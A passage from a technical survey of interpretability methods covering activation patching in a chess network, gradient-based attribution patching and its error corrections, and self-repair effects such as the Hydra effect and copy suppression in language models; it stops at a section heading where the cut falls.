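Steering and examples contribute separate terms, so their effects add. After fitting a, b, γ and α, the researchers predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths they had left out of the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. This supports additivity between steering and examples, at least for moderate steering and for behaviour averaged over many prompts, but not additivity among the examples themselves. Independent examples of equal weight would contribute in proportion to N, but the researchers added the exponent because earlier work had found that later examples count for less.

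Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, studied pairs of experimental results, one supporting a biological hypothesis and one against it. They measured how far the weight a model gave the pair together differed from the sum of the weights it gave each result alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering without written reasoning, the gap was 7.54 decibans, a factor of 5.7 in the odds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate probabilities reduced the gap to below 1 deciban.

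A gap isn't always an error, because a good reasoner shouldn't add the weights of two results that depend on each other. But training for accuracy nearly removed the gap, which suggests that most of it was error. Another version of the model, trained as a classifier, made the best forecasts overall and still had a gap of 4.16 decibans, so a model can evidently forecast well without adding evidence consistently.

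Counting letters is a cleaner case, since every letter should have the same weight. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed seven models a sequence of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two letters had occurred more often. They estimated how much each position affected the answer. When the models answered directly, the last few letters affected the answer far more than those in the middle. When the models reasoned in writing first, the weights were nearly equal. All seven models are fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters active per token.

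Even where weights do add, equal log-odds don't imply equal beliefs. Someone who has seen 5 heads in 10 tosses and someone who has seen 500 in 1,000 both predict 50%, but the next few tosses should move the first person more. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this in language models by steering them to the prediction that a record of outcomes would produce. In two models with 8 billion parameters, sixteen new observations undid the steered prediction, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. A patch can similarly move the log-odds as far as a piece of evidence would without making the model respond to later evidence in the same way.

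### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) applies activation patching to Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with an external search through future moves. The network reads a position and assigns a probability to every legal move. The paper studies the network without the search to test whether it considers future moves internally or relies on what good moves usually look like.

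The network is a transformer with 15 layers of 24 attention heads. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so a researcher can patch one square at one layer. In one of the study's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black's pawn captures it (the second), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (the third). If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

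The choice of puzzles and contrasts matters a great deal here. The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a much smaller network doesn't. For each one they built a corrupted position by making one small change, which could be adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept only changes that passed three tests:

- Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10%.
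- The small network's log-odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2.
- The position doesn't become much better for the player, since that usually means an obvious new move has appeared.

From the remaining changes, they chose the one that altered the small network's output least. A simple feature that both networks respond to would then be mostly the same in the two positions, so patching it would have little effect. The remaining effect comes from whatever lets Leela detect a difference that the small network does not.

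The researchers measured full effects by noising one square at a time and scored each patch by the drop in the log-odds of the best move. The square with the changed piece mattered most in early layers, and the target square of the first move, from which the network computes that move's logit, mattered most in the last layers. In between, the target square of the third move stood out. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88 nats. The largest effect among the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55 nats.

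A drop of 1.88 in log-odds divides the odds by about 6.6. This lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, or from 99% to 94%. Both changes count equally in log-odds, which is useful in a dataset where Leela's confidence in the best move ranges from 50% upwards. However, the scores are not normalised. The filters guarantee a gap of at least 2.2 nats between the clean and corrupted runs, but the gap may be much wider in many puzzles, so we can't tell from the 1.88 alone what share of it the square accounts for.

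Next, the researchers patched the output of each of the 360 heads. L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its highest attention weight ran from the first move's target square to the third move's, so the head brings information about the third move to the first move's target square, where the network uses it. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

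Other heads attend along the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square in the heads for the piece making that move, the log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking the same information in the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network seems to use these heads partly to compute what a piece could do after a future move.

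The evidence for look-ahead is strong in these puzzles but weaker for chess positions in general. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece, compared with 47% before filtering. Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the other 17%. For L12H12 the pattern reversed in those puzzles, with zeroing the single weight having less effect than zeroing all the others.

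*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) groups the puzzles according to which moves share a target square. In its notation, 112 means the first two moves end on one square and the third on another, as in the knight sacrifice.

| Type | Heads that matter most when patched |
|---|---|
| 112 | L12H12, with a drop of 0.73 in log-odds |
| 111 | L11H10 and L11H13 |
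| 122 and 123 | none strongly |

L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17 is more active in longer lines that don't. A head's average score therefore depends on the mix of puzzles, and the filter that selected hard puzzles also favoured the type in which L12H12 matters most. Someone who started with type 111 would have picked out different heads.

Cruz also tested positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of one move raised the log-odds of the other. This follows from the formula, because the rival move supplies nearly all of S, so weakening the rival raises the log-odds of the first move. More surprisingly, patching the third move's target square in one line often raised the log-odds of the first move in the other line. This suggests that the network compares the two continuations. But a positive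 score for one move can mean either that the patch supported that move or that it weakened the rival, and Cruz could tell which only by scoring both moves.

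## Estimating patching effects from gradients, from GPT-2 to 32-billion-parameter models

Exact patching needs a separate run of the network for every component. That was manageable for the 360 attention heads of the chess network, but patching every neuron at every token of a large language model is impractical. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such patches for one prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At a thousand runs per second, these patches would take a month.

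Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch instead of running it. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a quick way to find components worth patching exactly. The estimates can be badly wrong, and most later work has tried to detect or correct the errors.

### The first-order estimate

Let M(a) be the output score as a function of one component's activation a in the destination run, with everything after the component recomputed. Patching changes a by δ, the source value minus the destination value. The full effect is

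Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term of the Taylor expansion of M around a:

Δ ≈ ∇M(a)·δ

The gradient ∇M(a) holds one slope for each number in the activation, and the dot product multiplies each slope by the change in that number and adds up the results. One backward pass computes the gradient for every activation in the network, so the whole sweep takes four steps:

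1. Run the model on the source prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the destination prompt and save all activations.
3. Backpropagate from the score in the destination run.
4. For each component, take the dot product of its gradient and its change in activation.

Estimating patching effects from gradients takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda compares this with patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt, which takes 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much compute. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head at all positions together and then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter.

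An attention layer's estimate is also the sum of its heads' estimates, and an MLP layer's is the sum of its neurons'. Estimates from different layers can't be added this way, because an early head's estimate already includes its effect through later heads.

In Nanda's experience, the approximation is decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Normalisation is one likely reason. Suppose a patch replaces the residual stream at some position with a vector of the same length at a right angle to the old one. The length, and so the scale that normalisation divides by, stays the same, but a linear extrapolation from the old vector predicts a length of zero. Nanda suggests holding the scale fixed when taking the gradient, a remedy that Kramár and colleagues report but do not test.

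Nanda recommends using the estimates as a filter and then patching the highest-scoring components exactly. An overestimate then wastes one run, but an underestimate is worse because it can exclude an important component from exact patching.

### Edges and integrated gradients

The same idea works for edges, the connections between a sender and a later receiver. Swapping the sender's output changes the stream that the receiver reads by δ, so

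edge effect ≈ δ of the sender · gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input

The estimate for an edge approximates the effect that path patching measures. By the chain rule, a component's estimate is the sum of the estimates for all its outgoing edges. In the two-component network, A's estimate of 9 at the clean run is the sum of 3 for its edge to the output and 6 for its edge to B.

Syed, Rager and Conmy used these scores to search for circuits automatically, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP). It is very fast. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU. (They are not the Zhang and Wang of earlier sections.)

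Integrated gradients, the average of the slopes on the way from one activation to the other, give the full effect exactly if only one component moves:

Δ = ∫₀¹ ∇M(a + tδ)·δ dt

In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points, which requires one backward pass per point for each component. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten points require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take one GPU about 25 days per task.

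Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed EAP-IG, a version for edges that needs less compute because it moves all components from one run towards the other together. Ten points between the runs then take ten backward passes in total. But the result no longer estimates the effect of patching a single component, because each gradient comes from a run in which all the other components have moved too.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

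Kramár and colleagues found two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components in Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters.

One is saturation. An attention head uses softmax to turn its scores for the earlier positions into weights. With two positions, the weight on the first is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the first position's score minus the second's. Suppose g is 6 in the destination run and −6 in the source run. Patching in the source value lowers the weight from 99.75% to 0.25%, a change of −0.995. But the curve is nearly flat at g = 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the gradient estimate for the same change in g of −12 is only −0.03, even though the patch moves almost all of the head's attention to the other position.

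The fix is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after them:

Δ ≈ Σ (new weight − old weight) · slope of M with respect to that weight

The sum runs over all positions the head can attend to. Correcting all queries and keys this way takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, so the full effect is 1. If the gradient estimate overestimates the size of the indirect effect by only about 11%, it gives −10 for that part and zero for the total.

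To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's output each time. They then combine the absolute values:

score = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |estimate with layer ℓ blocked|, summed over the L layers

In the example, blocking the layer that carries the −10 leaves an estimate of +10. If the model has 12 layers and no other layer matters, the score is 10/11, or about 0.9, instead of zero. This step is called GradDrop, and the method with both fixes is called AtP*.

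GradDrop recovered three neurons in Pythia-12B whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the full effect, as expected if the indirect effects nearly cancel the direct one. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect effects.

The study reports the gains mostly as ranks and the amount of compute needed. For attention on a prompt about cities and countries, the softmax fix produced most of the improvement. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, the softmax fix alone for attention over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

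Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and tested it on Pythia-410M. AtP* lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but the error for neurons, measured before their activation function, fell only from 35.2% to 33.8%.

Both fixes can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues also propose a check. After setting aside the top-scoring components, they patch random subsets of the rest and compare the subsets that contain a given component with those that don't. This gives an upper bound, at a chosen level of confidence, on the effect of any component the estimates missed. The check assumes that the effects of components roughly add.

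Two methods from 2025 change the backward pass in other ways. GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation. When several positions carry the same information, lowering the attention score of one shifts weight to the others and barely changes the output. Each position therefore gets a small gradient, even if the head depends heavily on them together. GIM removes the term in the softmax gradient that causes this underestimate. RelP (relevance patching), by Jafari and colleagues, makes a broader change by replacing the gradients with propagation coefficients, which are rules for dividing a layer's output among its inputs.

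How well GIM performs depends on how error is measured. In Zhang and Wang's test on Pythia-410M, it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But when they evaluated only the five components with the largest effects, GIM did worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 tasks. They note that its designers aimed for faithful circuits rather than accurate scores for single components.

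### Curvature and the reliability score

Zhang and Wang analyse the error by keeping one more term of the Taylor expansion:

Δ = ∇M(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's activation. The product δᵀHδ measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L₃ between the original and patched activations, the remainder is at most L₃·‖δ‖³/6, so for small patches the second term accounts for nearly all the error.

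Calculating the whole Hessian would take a lot of compute, but the correction requires only the Hessian's product with δ. The researchers compute this product by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. The corrected estimate takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass.

They use the ratio of the second term to the first as a reliability score:

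R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M(a)·δ|

When R is close to zero, the estimate is probably good. When R is near 1, the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could double or cancel it. In the attention example, the first term is −0.03 and the second is −0.18, so R is about 6.

On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better when the researchers left out the quarter of components with the smallest changes or the smallest effects.

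The researchers report that correcting only components with a high R captured 97% of the improvement on one task with 28% of the compute. However, the numerator of R is the correction, so anyone who has calculated R for a component can add the correction without extra compute. Flagging components therefore saves compute only when the next step is more computationally demanding, such as an exact patch.

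Their main claim is that the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, and that a component's own nonlinearity predicts it poorly. Across three model families, the curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

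Another of their results fits this claim less well. Researchers can patch a neuron before or after its activation function. The exact effect is the same either way, but only the estimate made before the function has to approximate it with a straight line. On Pythia-410M, the typical error was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, so most of the error in the first estimate seems to come from that approximation. The second derivative at the starting point can still predict this error badly if the patch moves the neuron a long way, as in the attention example. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to score neurons after the activation function to avoid this error, and doing so takes no extra computation.

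The second-order correction lowered the error to 11.7% for neurons measured before the function, and from 4.1% to 1.1% for attention heads.

### Correcting in several steps

A single correction can overshoot or fall short when the patch is large. The multi-step version divides the path into K equal parts, each with a change of s = δ/K:

1. Start with an estimate of zero and the component at its destination value a.
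2. Compute the gradient and the Hessian product at the current value.
3. Add gradient·s + ½ sᵀHs to the estimate.
4. Move the component's value by s.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been K parts.

With K steps, the bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K², so five steps reduce it to 1/25 of its one-step value. In the attention example, the methods give these results.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
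|---|---|
| One gradient | −0.030 |
| One gradient with the second-order term | −0.206 |
| Average of five gradients along the path | −0.984 |
| Five steps with second-order terms | −0.991 |
| Exact change | −0.995 |

The second-order term at the start recovers only a fifth of the change, because the curve is nearly flat there and bends later. Both methods that evaluate points further along the path estimate the change well.

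Zhang and Wang tested models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The next table gives the average error, as a share of the range of exact effects, for the five components with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
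| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

The largest improvement on a big model was for name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, where five steps removed 82% of the error. On factual recall, the error fell by only 8% in the same model and 6% in Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error on name completion.

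The factual results are puzzling. Integrated gradients and the multi-step correction should both approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On Gemma-2-2B the two agree almost perfectly with each other, yet both are about 40% off. In Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. More points should have reduced the error if curvature were the only cause, so some of it probably has another source, such as numerical precision or a mismatch between the exact patches and the path that the gradients follow.

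The cost comparison is also less clear than it looks. By Zhang and Wang's count, the five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients both take ten backward passes per head. They ran the first on Llama-3.1-8B and judged the second infeasible, because their correction can process all heads in one batch. But the batched product gives component i the value

½ δᵢᵀ(Hᵢ₁δ₁ + Hᵢ₂δ₂ + … + Hᵢₙδₙ)

Only the Hᵢᵢ term belongs to component i alone. The other terms come from its interactions with other components, which patching component i alone doesn't involve. The correction still reduced the error against exact patches, so these extra terms can't have added too much error in the cases tested.

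The correction can change which components a researcher picks. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head in the name-completion circuit, has the seventh-largest exact effect, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimates 0.17 and ranks it 27th of 144. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's R of 1.32 is well above the threshold.

However, the correction changed most rankings only slightly. On the same task, 95% of the 20 heads that attribution patching ranked highest were already among the 20 with the largest exact effects, and the correction raised this to 100%.

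### Learning the errors from exact patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) presents Guided-AP, a method that uses a few exact patches to correct gradient-based estimates. Each exact patch measures the error in one estimate, and that measurement can help correct other estimates if they have similar errors. Guided-AP does this within one prompt or across many.

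Within a prompt, it relies on many components having errors of the same sign. For a layer of neurons, the procedure is:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample evenly from the groups.
3. Patch the sampled neurons exactly and compute each one's error, the exact effect minus the estimate.
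4. Add the median of these errors to the estimates of all neurons that remain unmeasured.
5. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimates.

The researchers limited exact patches to 256 per layer, and each layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons. They compared Guided-AP with using the same computing time only for exact patches of the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The table shows how much lower the average error was with Guided-AP.

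| Model | Name completion | Factual recall | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the shift made the results worse in eight of the nine settings.

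These gains matter less for finding important components than their size suggests. On Gemma-2-9B, both methods identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the improvement is mainly in thousands of small scores. Part of the improvement may also come from correcting for rounding. Every exact effect is calculated by subtracting the same baseline score, so a rounding error in the baseline shifts all the exact effects equally and looks like a shared error in the estimates. When the researchers recomputed the final scores at higher precision, the improvement on Gemma-2-9B fell somewhat, to between 10% and 23%.

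Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the task. To reach an average error of 1% on name completion, it needed 2.1 seconds per layer, compared with 16.4 seconds for exact patches alone. On subject–verb agreement, exact patches alone reached that target in 0.4 seconds, faster than Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

Across prompts, the method relies on each component's error recurring. The researchers patch some heads exactly on a few calibration prompts and record their average errors. Then they correct each head's average effect over new prompts without patching anything on those prompts:

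corrected average = average estimate + average error on the calibration prompts

On factual completion, this correction lowered the error by 75% to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with uncorrected estimates, an easier baseline than the one used for single prompts. Averaging the exact effects measured by the calibration patches gave 6 to 15 times as much error as using those patches to learn the estimates' errors.

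The correction can increase the error. It helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. For name completion in Qwen2.5, it raised the error by 52%. The researchers attribute this to their choice of calibration patches, which favoured heads with large estimates. On subject–verb agreement, they found no reliable improvement. Where the correction helps, they project that it takes 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as it uses.

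Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang co-wrote both 2026 papers on correcting the estimates, so the second is not an independent test of the first. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had lower errors than the second-order corrections at the settings Zhang and colleagues tried. A replication by another group, with its own code for the exact patches, could also help explain the large errors that remain on factual recall.

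### Two robot models

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) tests attribution patching without these corrections on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which generate a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. The researchers changed the instruction, for instance by replacing "left" with "right", swapping a word for a synonym or deleting the whole text. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time in the part of the model that generates movements, and measured the model's error in predicting the recorded movement.

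In the subset of layers checked with exact patches, gradient estimates of the patching effects correlated strongly with the exact effects for GR00T (r = 0.946), but not significantly for π0.5 (r = 0.089).

The clearest failures in π0.5 came from instructions with reversed directions. In four layers, the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the exact effects were negative and far larger in magnitude, from about −0.05 to −0.35. Excluding these instructions hardly improved the correlation (r = 0.097), so the problem isn't limited to them.

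Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that saturation or a threshold caused the wrong signs. The patches also replaced an entire layer's attention output, a larger change than patching the single heads for which Nanda found the approximation adequate. But the estimates worked in GR00T, where the patches were just as coarse. The study's gradient-based conclusions about which layers of π0.5 use the instruction are therefore much less secure than those about GR00T.

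### Accurate single effects don't give joint effects

All these corrections aim at the effect of patching one component. A perfect estimate of that effect still says nothing about what happens when a researcher patches the component together with others. For two components in the same layer, the second-order expansion gives

joint effect ≈ Δ₁ + Δ₂ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂

The last term depends on how changing one component alters the slope for the other. Neither Δ₁ nor Δ₂ contains this term, so estimating them more accurately cannot recover it.

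## When other components compensate for a missing one

The three name movers in GPT-2 small write the answer in the name-completion task. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only about 0.18, or 5% of the original 3.56. The heads write much more than that into the output. In the denoising scores from Vaidvanathan and colleagues given earlier, restoring the heads one at a time raises the logit difference by a total of 4.49.

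Wang and colleagues repeated their path patching with the name movers knocked out to see which heads now wrote the answer. Several heads that had contributed a little before the knockout became the main contributors. The researchers defined the eight backup name movers as the heads that had a direct effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Before the knockout, four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) already resembled name movers, two copied both names about equally, one preferred the first "John", and one attended to the second "John". The next section covers a 2026 re-measurement in which only some of the eight responded to the loss of the name movers.

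The negative name movers changed too. Head 10.7 began to raise the logit difference, and the other head lowered it less than before. The compensation therefore came partly from heads that took over the missing work and partly from heads that no longer lowered the logit difference as much.

### A direct effect of 3 and a full effect of 1

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit difference, but removing A lowers the logit difference by only 1. A later component C must have made up the other 2. Researchers call this self-repair and measure it as

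self-repair = change in the output − change in A's direct effect = −1 − (−3) = 2

C can supply the 2 in either of two ways.

| | A | C | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is a backup, A present | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| C is a backup, A removed | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C opposes A, A present | 3 | −2 | 4 | 5 |
| C opposes A, A removed | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

In both cases, direct-only patching gives A a score of 3 and ordinary noising gives it a score of 1, so these scores don't distinguish the two. We can tell them apart by measuring C's own contribution before and after removing A, or by removing A and C together, which lowers the output to 2 if C is a backup but leaves it at 4 if C opposes A.

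The full effect of 1 means something different in each case. If C opposes A, A's net effect on the normal output is only 1, because C subtracts 2 whenever A adds 3. If C is a backup, A adds 3 in the normal run, and the low score shows only that the model performs almost as well without A.

### The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter model

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in a larger model, a 32-layer one from the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They named the pattern after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

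For each layer, they used direct logit attribution to calculate the direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer. They then measured the full effect by replacing the layer's output at the last position with its output on 15 other prompts from the dataset. For most prompts and layers, the full effect was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because removing a layer's output also removes anything that later layers would have used from it.

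To explain the gap, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effect of every later layer. In their examples, a single later attention layer contributed much more than before. When they removed attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more while the other attention layers hardly changed. The late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, lowered it less.

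They added up these changes to get the total compensation for each removal:

compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after the removal − direct effect before it)

They then fitted a straight line relating the compensation to the removed layer's direct effect. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 3 would have a full effect of about 0.9. The line fit best at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. The relation did not hold at either end of the model, because early layers have almost no direct effect to restore and the last layers have little after them that could compensate.

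The name "Hydra effect" only partly fits these results. At layer 23, nearly all the compensation came from MLP layers that opposed the answer less, as in the second case in the table. Attention layers that took over the missing work mattered more when the researchers removed earlier layers.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied smaller changes on more varied text. They removed single heads rather than whole layers in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and instead of factual prompts they used the Pile, the large text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, because most heads matter for only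 a few tokens.

In all three families, many heads in the later layers had a smaller full effect than direct effect. On average, the rest of the model compensated only partly for a missing head, and the amount varied widely from token to token. For one head in Pythia-410M, it could restore almost nothing on one token and more than the head had contributed on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, such as head 14 in layer 20, the direct effect hardly predicted the result of removal. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar variation when ablating whole layers, so the size of the ablation can't be the only cause.

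Rushing and Nanda argue that incomplete repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than it might seem, because a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses much of its score usually still stands out. But borderline heads can fall below a threshold, and on a narrow task the repair can be nearly complete, as it was for the name movers.

### How normalisation restores part of the loss

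In Pythia-1B, the attention heads and the MLP in each layer work in parallel, so no component reads the output of a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found repair for some of these heads. Only the final normalisation can cause it, because it divides the whole residual stream by a scale that depends on the stream's length. If the scale is s before the removal and s′ after it, then

change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) · original logit + (s/s′) · change in the head's direct effect

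When s′ is smaller than s, the first term raises the logit. In the earlier example, a head contributed 1 to a logit of 20, but removing it lowered the logit by only about 0.6. The first term adds 0.41 in that case, and the second subtracts 1.02.

The scale tends to shrink because heads that help predict the right token often write in a similar direction to other components, so removing one shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda checked this for a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank in 91% of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, in 99% when they replaced it with its mean, and in every case when they replaced it with zero. Zero-ablating another head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though that head had also been raising it.

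Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Dividing by small direct effects gave extreme values, so they limited the share for each token to between 0 and 100%. They warn that the 30% could partly reflect tokens where normalisation restored more than the direct effect. They also sometimes describe the figure as 30% of the repair, which would be a smaller amount because the repair is usually incomplete.

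As with direct logit attribution, normalisation matters much less when the score is a logit difference. In the name-completion task, a 2% smaller scale would restore the logit difference by only about 0.07, so the compensation for the name movers must come almost entirely from other components.

### Neurons that oppose earlier components

To find the rest of the repair, Rushing and Nanda looked at single neurons in the last MLP layer. Many of the neurons that contributed most to the repair had been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons restored at least 10% of one late head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

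A few neurons often seemed to account for most of the layer's repair, but adding up the largest positive changes can overstate their share. Roughly 40% of the neurons changed by small amounts in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. The strongest neurons also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens tested, so researchers could not list the repairing neurons once and freeze the same ones in every later experiment.

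### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers, is the best-understood example of a component that opposes others. *Copy Suppression* illustrates its behavior with the text "All's fair in love and". Earlier components predict "love" again because it has just occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

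Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, a query containing a prediction of the token matches that token's own key best. For 84.7%, the token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most when it attends to that token. The researchers then removed everything the head does except attending to predicted tokens and lowering their logits. The head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for ordinary web text.

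This behaviour is enough to cause self-repair. In the name-completion task, removing the name movers weakens the prediction of "Mary" in the residual stream, so head 10.7 attends less to "Mary" and lowers that name's logit less. The two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the repair by later heads.

Most of the remaining repair came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when a name mover copies it, whereas negative heads attend to it more. To find out what the backup heads respond to, the researchers removed the direction for the right name from the change in the heads' queries. Most backup heads responded almost as before, so they must be responding to something else.

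A negative head can also compensate for the loss of another negative head. Head 10.7 normally weakens a prediction before it reaches the other negative head, 11.10. Removing 10.7 leaves the prediction stronger when it reaches 11.10, so 11.10 suppresses it more and partly compensates for the removal.

### Learned function or by-product

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. A model trained this way does better if other parts can take over. But McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, although it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself occasionally damages components and so favors robustness, but they don't test this.

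Copy suppression and normalisation don't need an explanation of this kind. Head 10.7 improves predictions on ordinary text, and removing its direct effect changes the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. This is enough to explain why training produces the head, and its role in self-repair is a result of how it works. Normalisation rescales every residual stream, whether or not a component is missing.

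Backup heads are harder to explain as a by-product. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer corrects errors that remain in the prediction after earlier layers. On this view, a backup head is an ordinary head that can do the same job as an earlier one, but the job is usually already done unless the earlier head is missing.

Some of their evidence supports this hypothesis. The backup name movers do copy names in other text, and they start to do so in the name-completion task when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 medium that writes less when they add its own output to its input, as it would if its output depended on whether the work was already done. But they saw no sign of repair for previous-token and induction heads, and the S-inhibition heads don't fit the hypothesis either, so it can cover only some kinds of work.

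Ablation may also cause some of the compensation by creating combinations of activations that never occur in normal runs, a form of the spoofing described earlier. We may then learn little from the model's response about how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda therefore recommend freezing the normalisation scale, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation.

### Evidence from 2026

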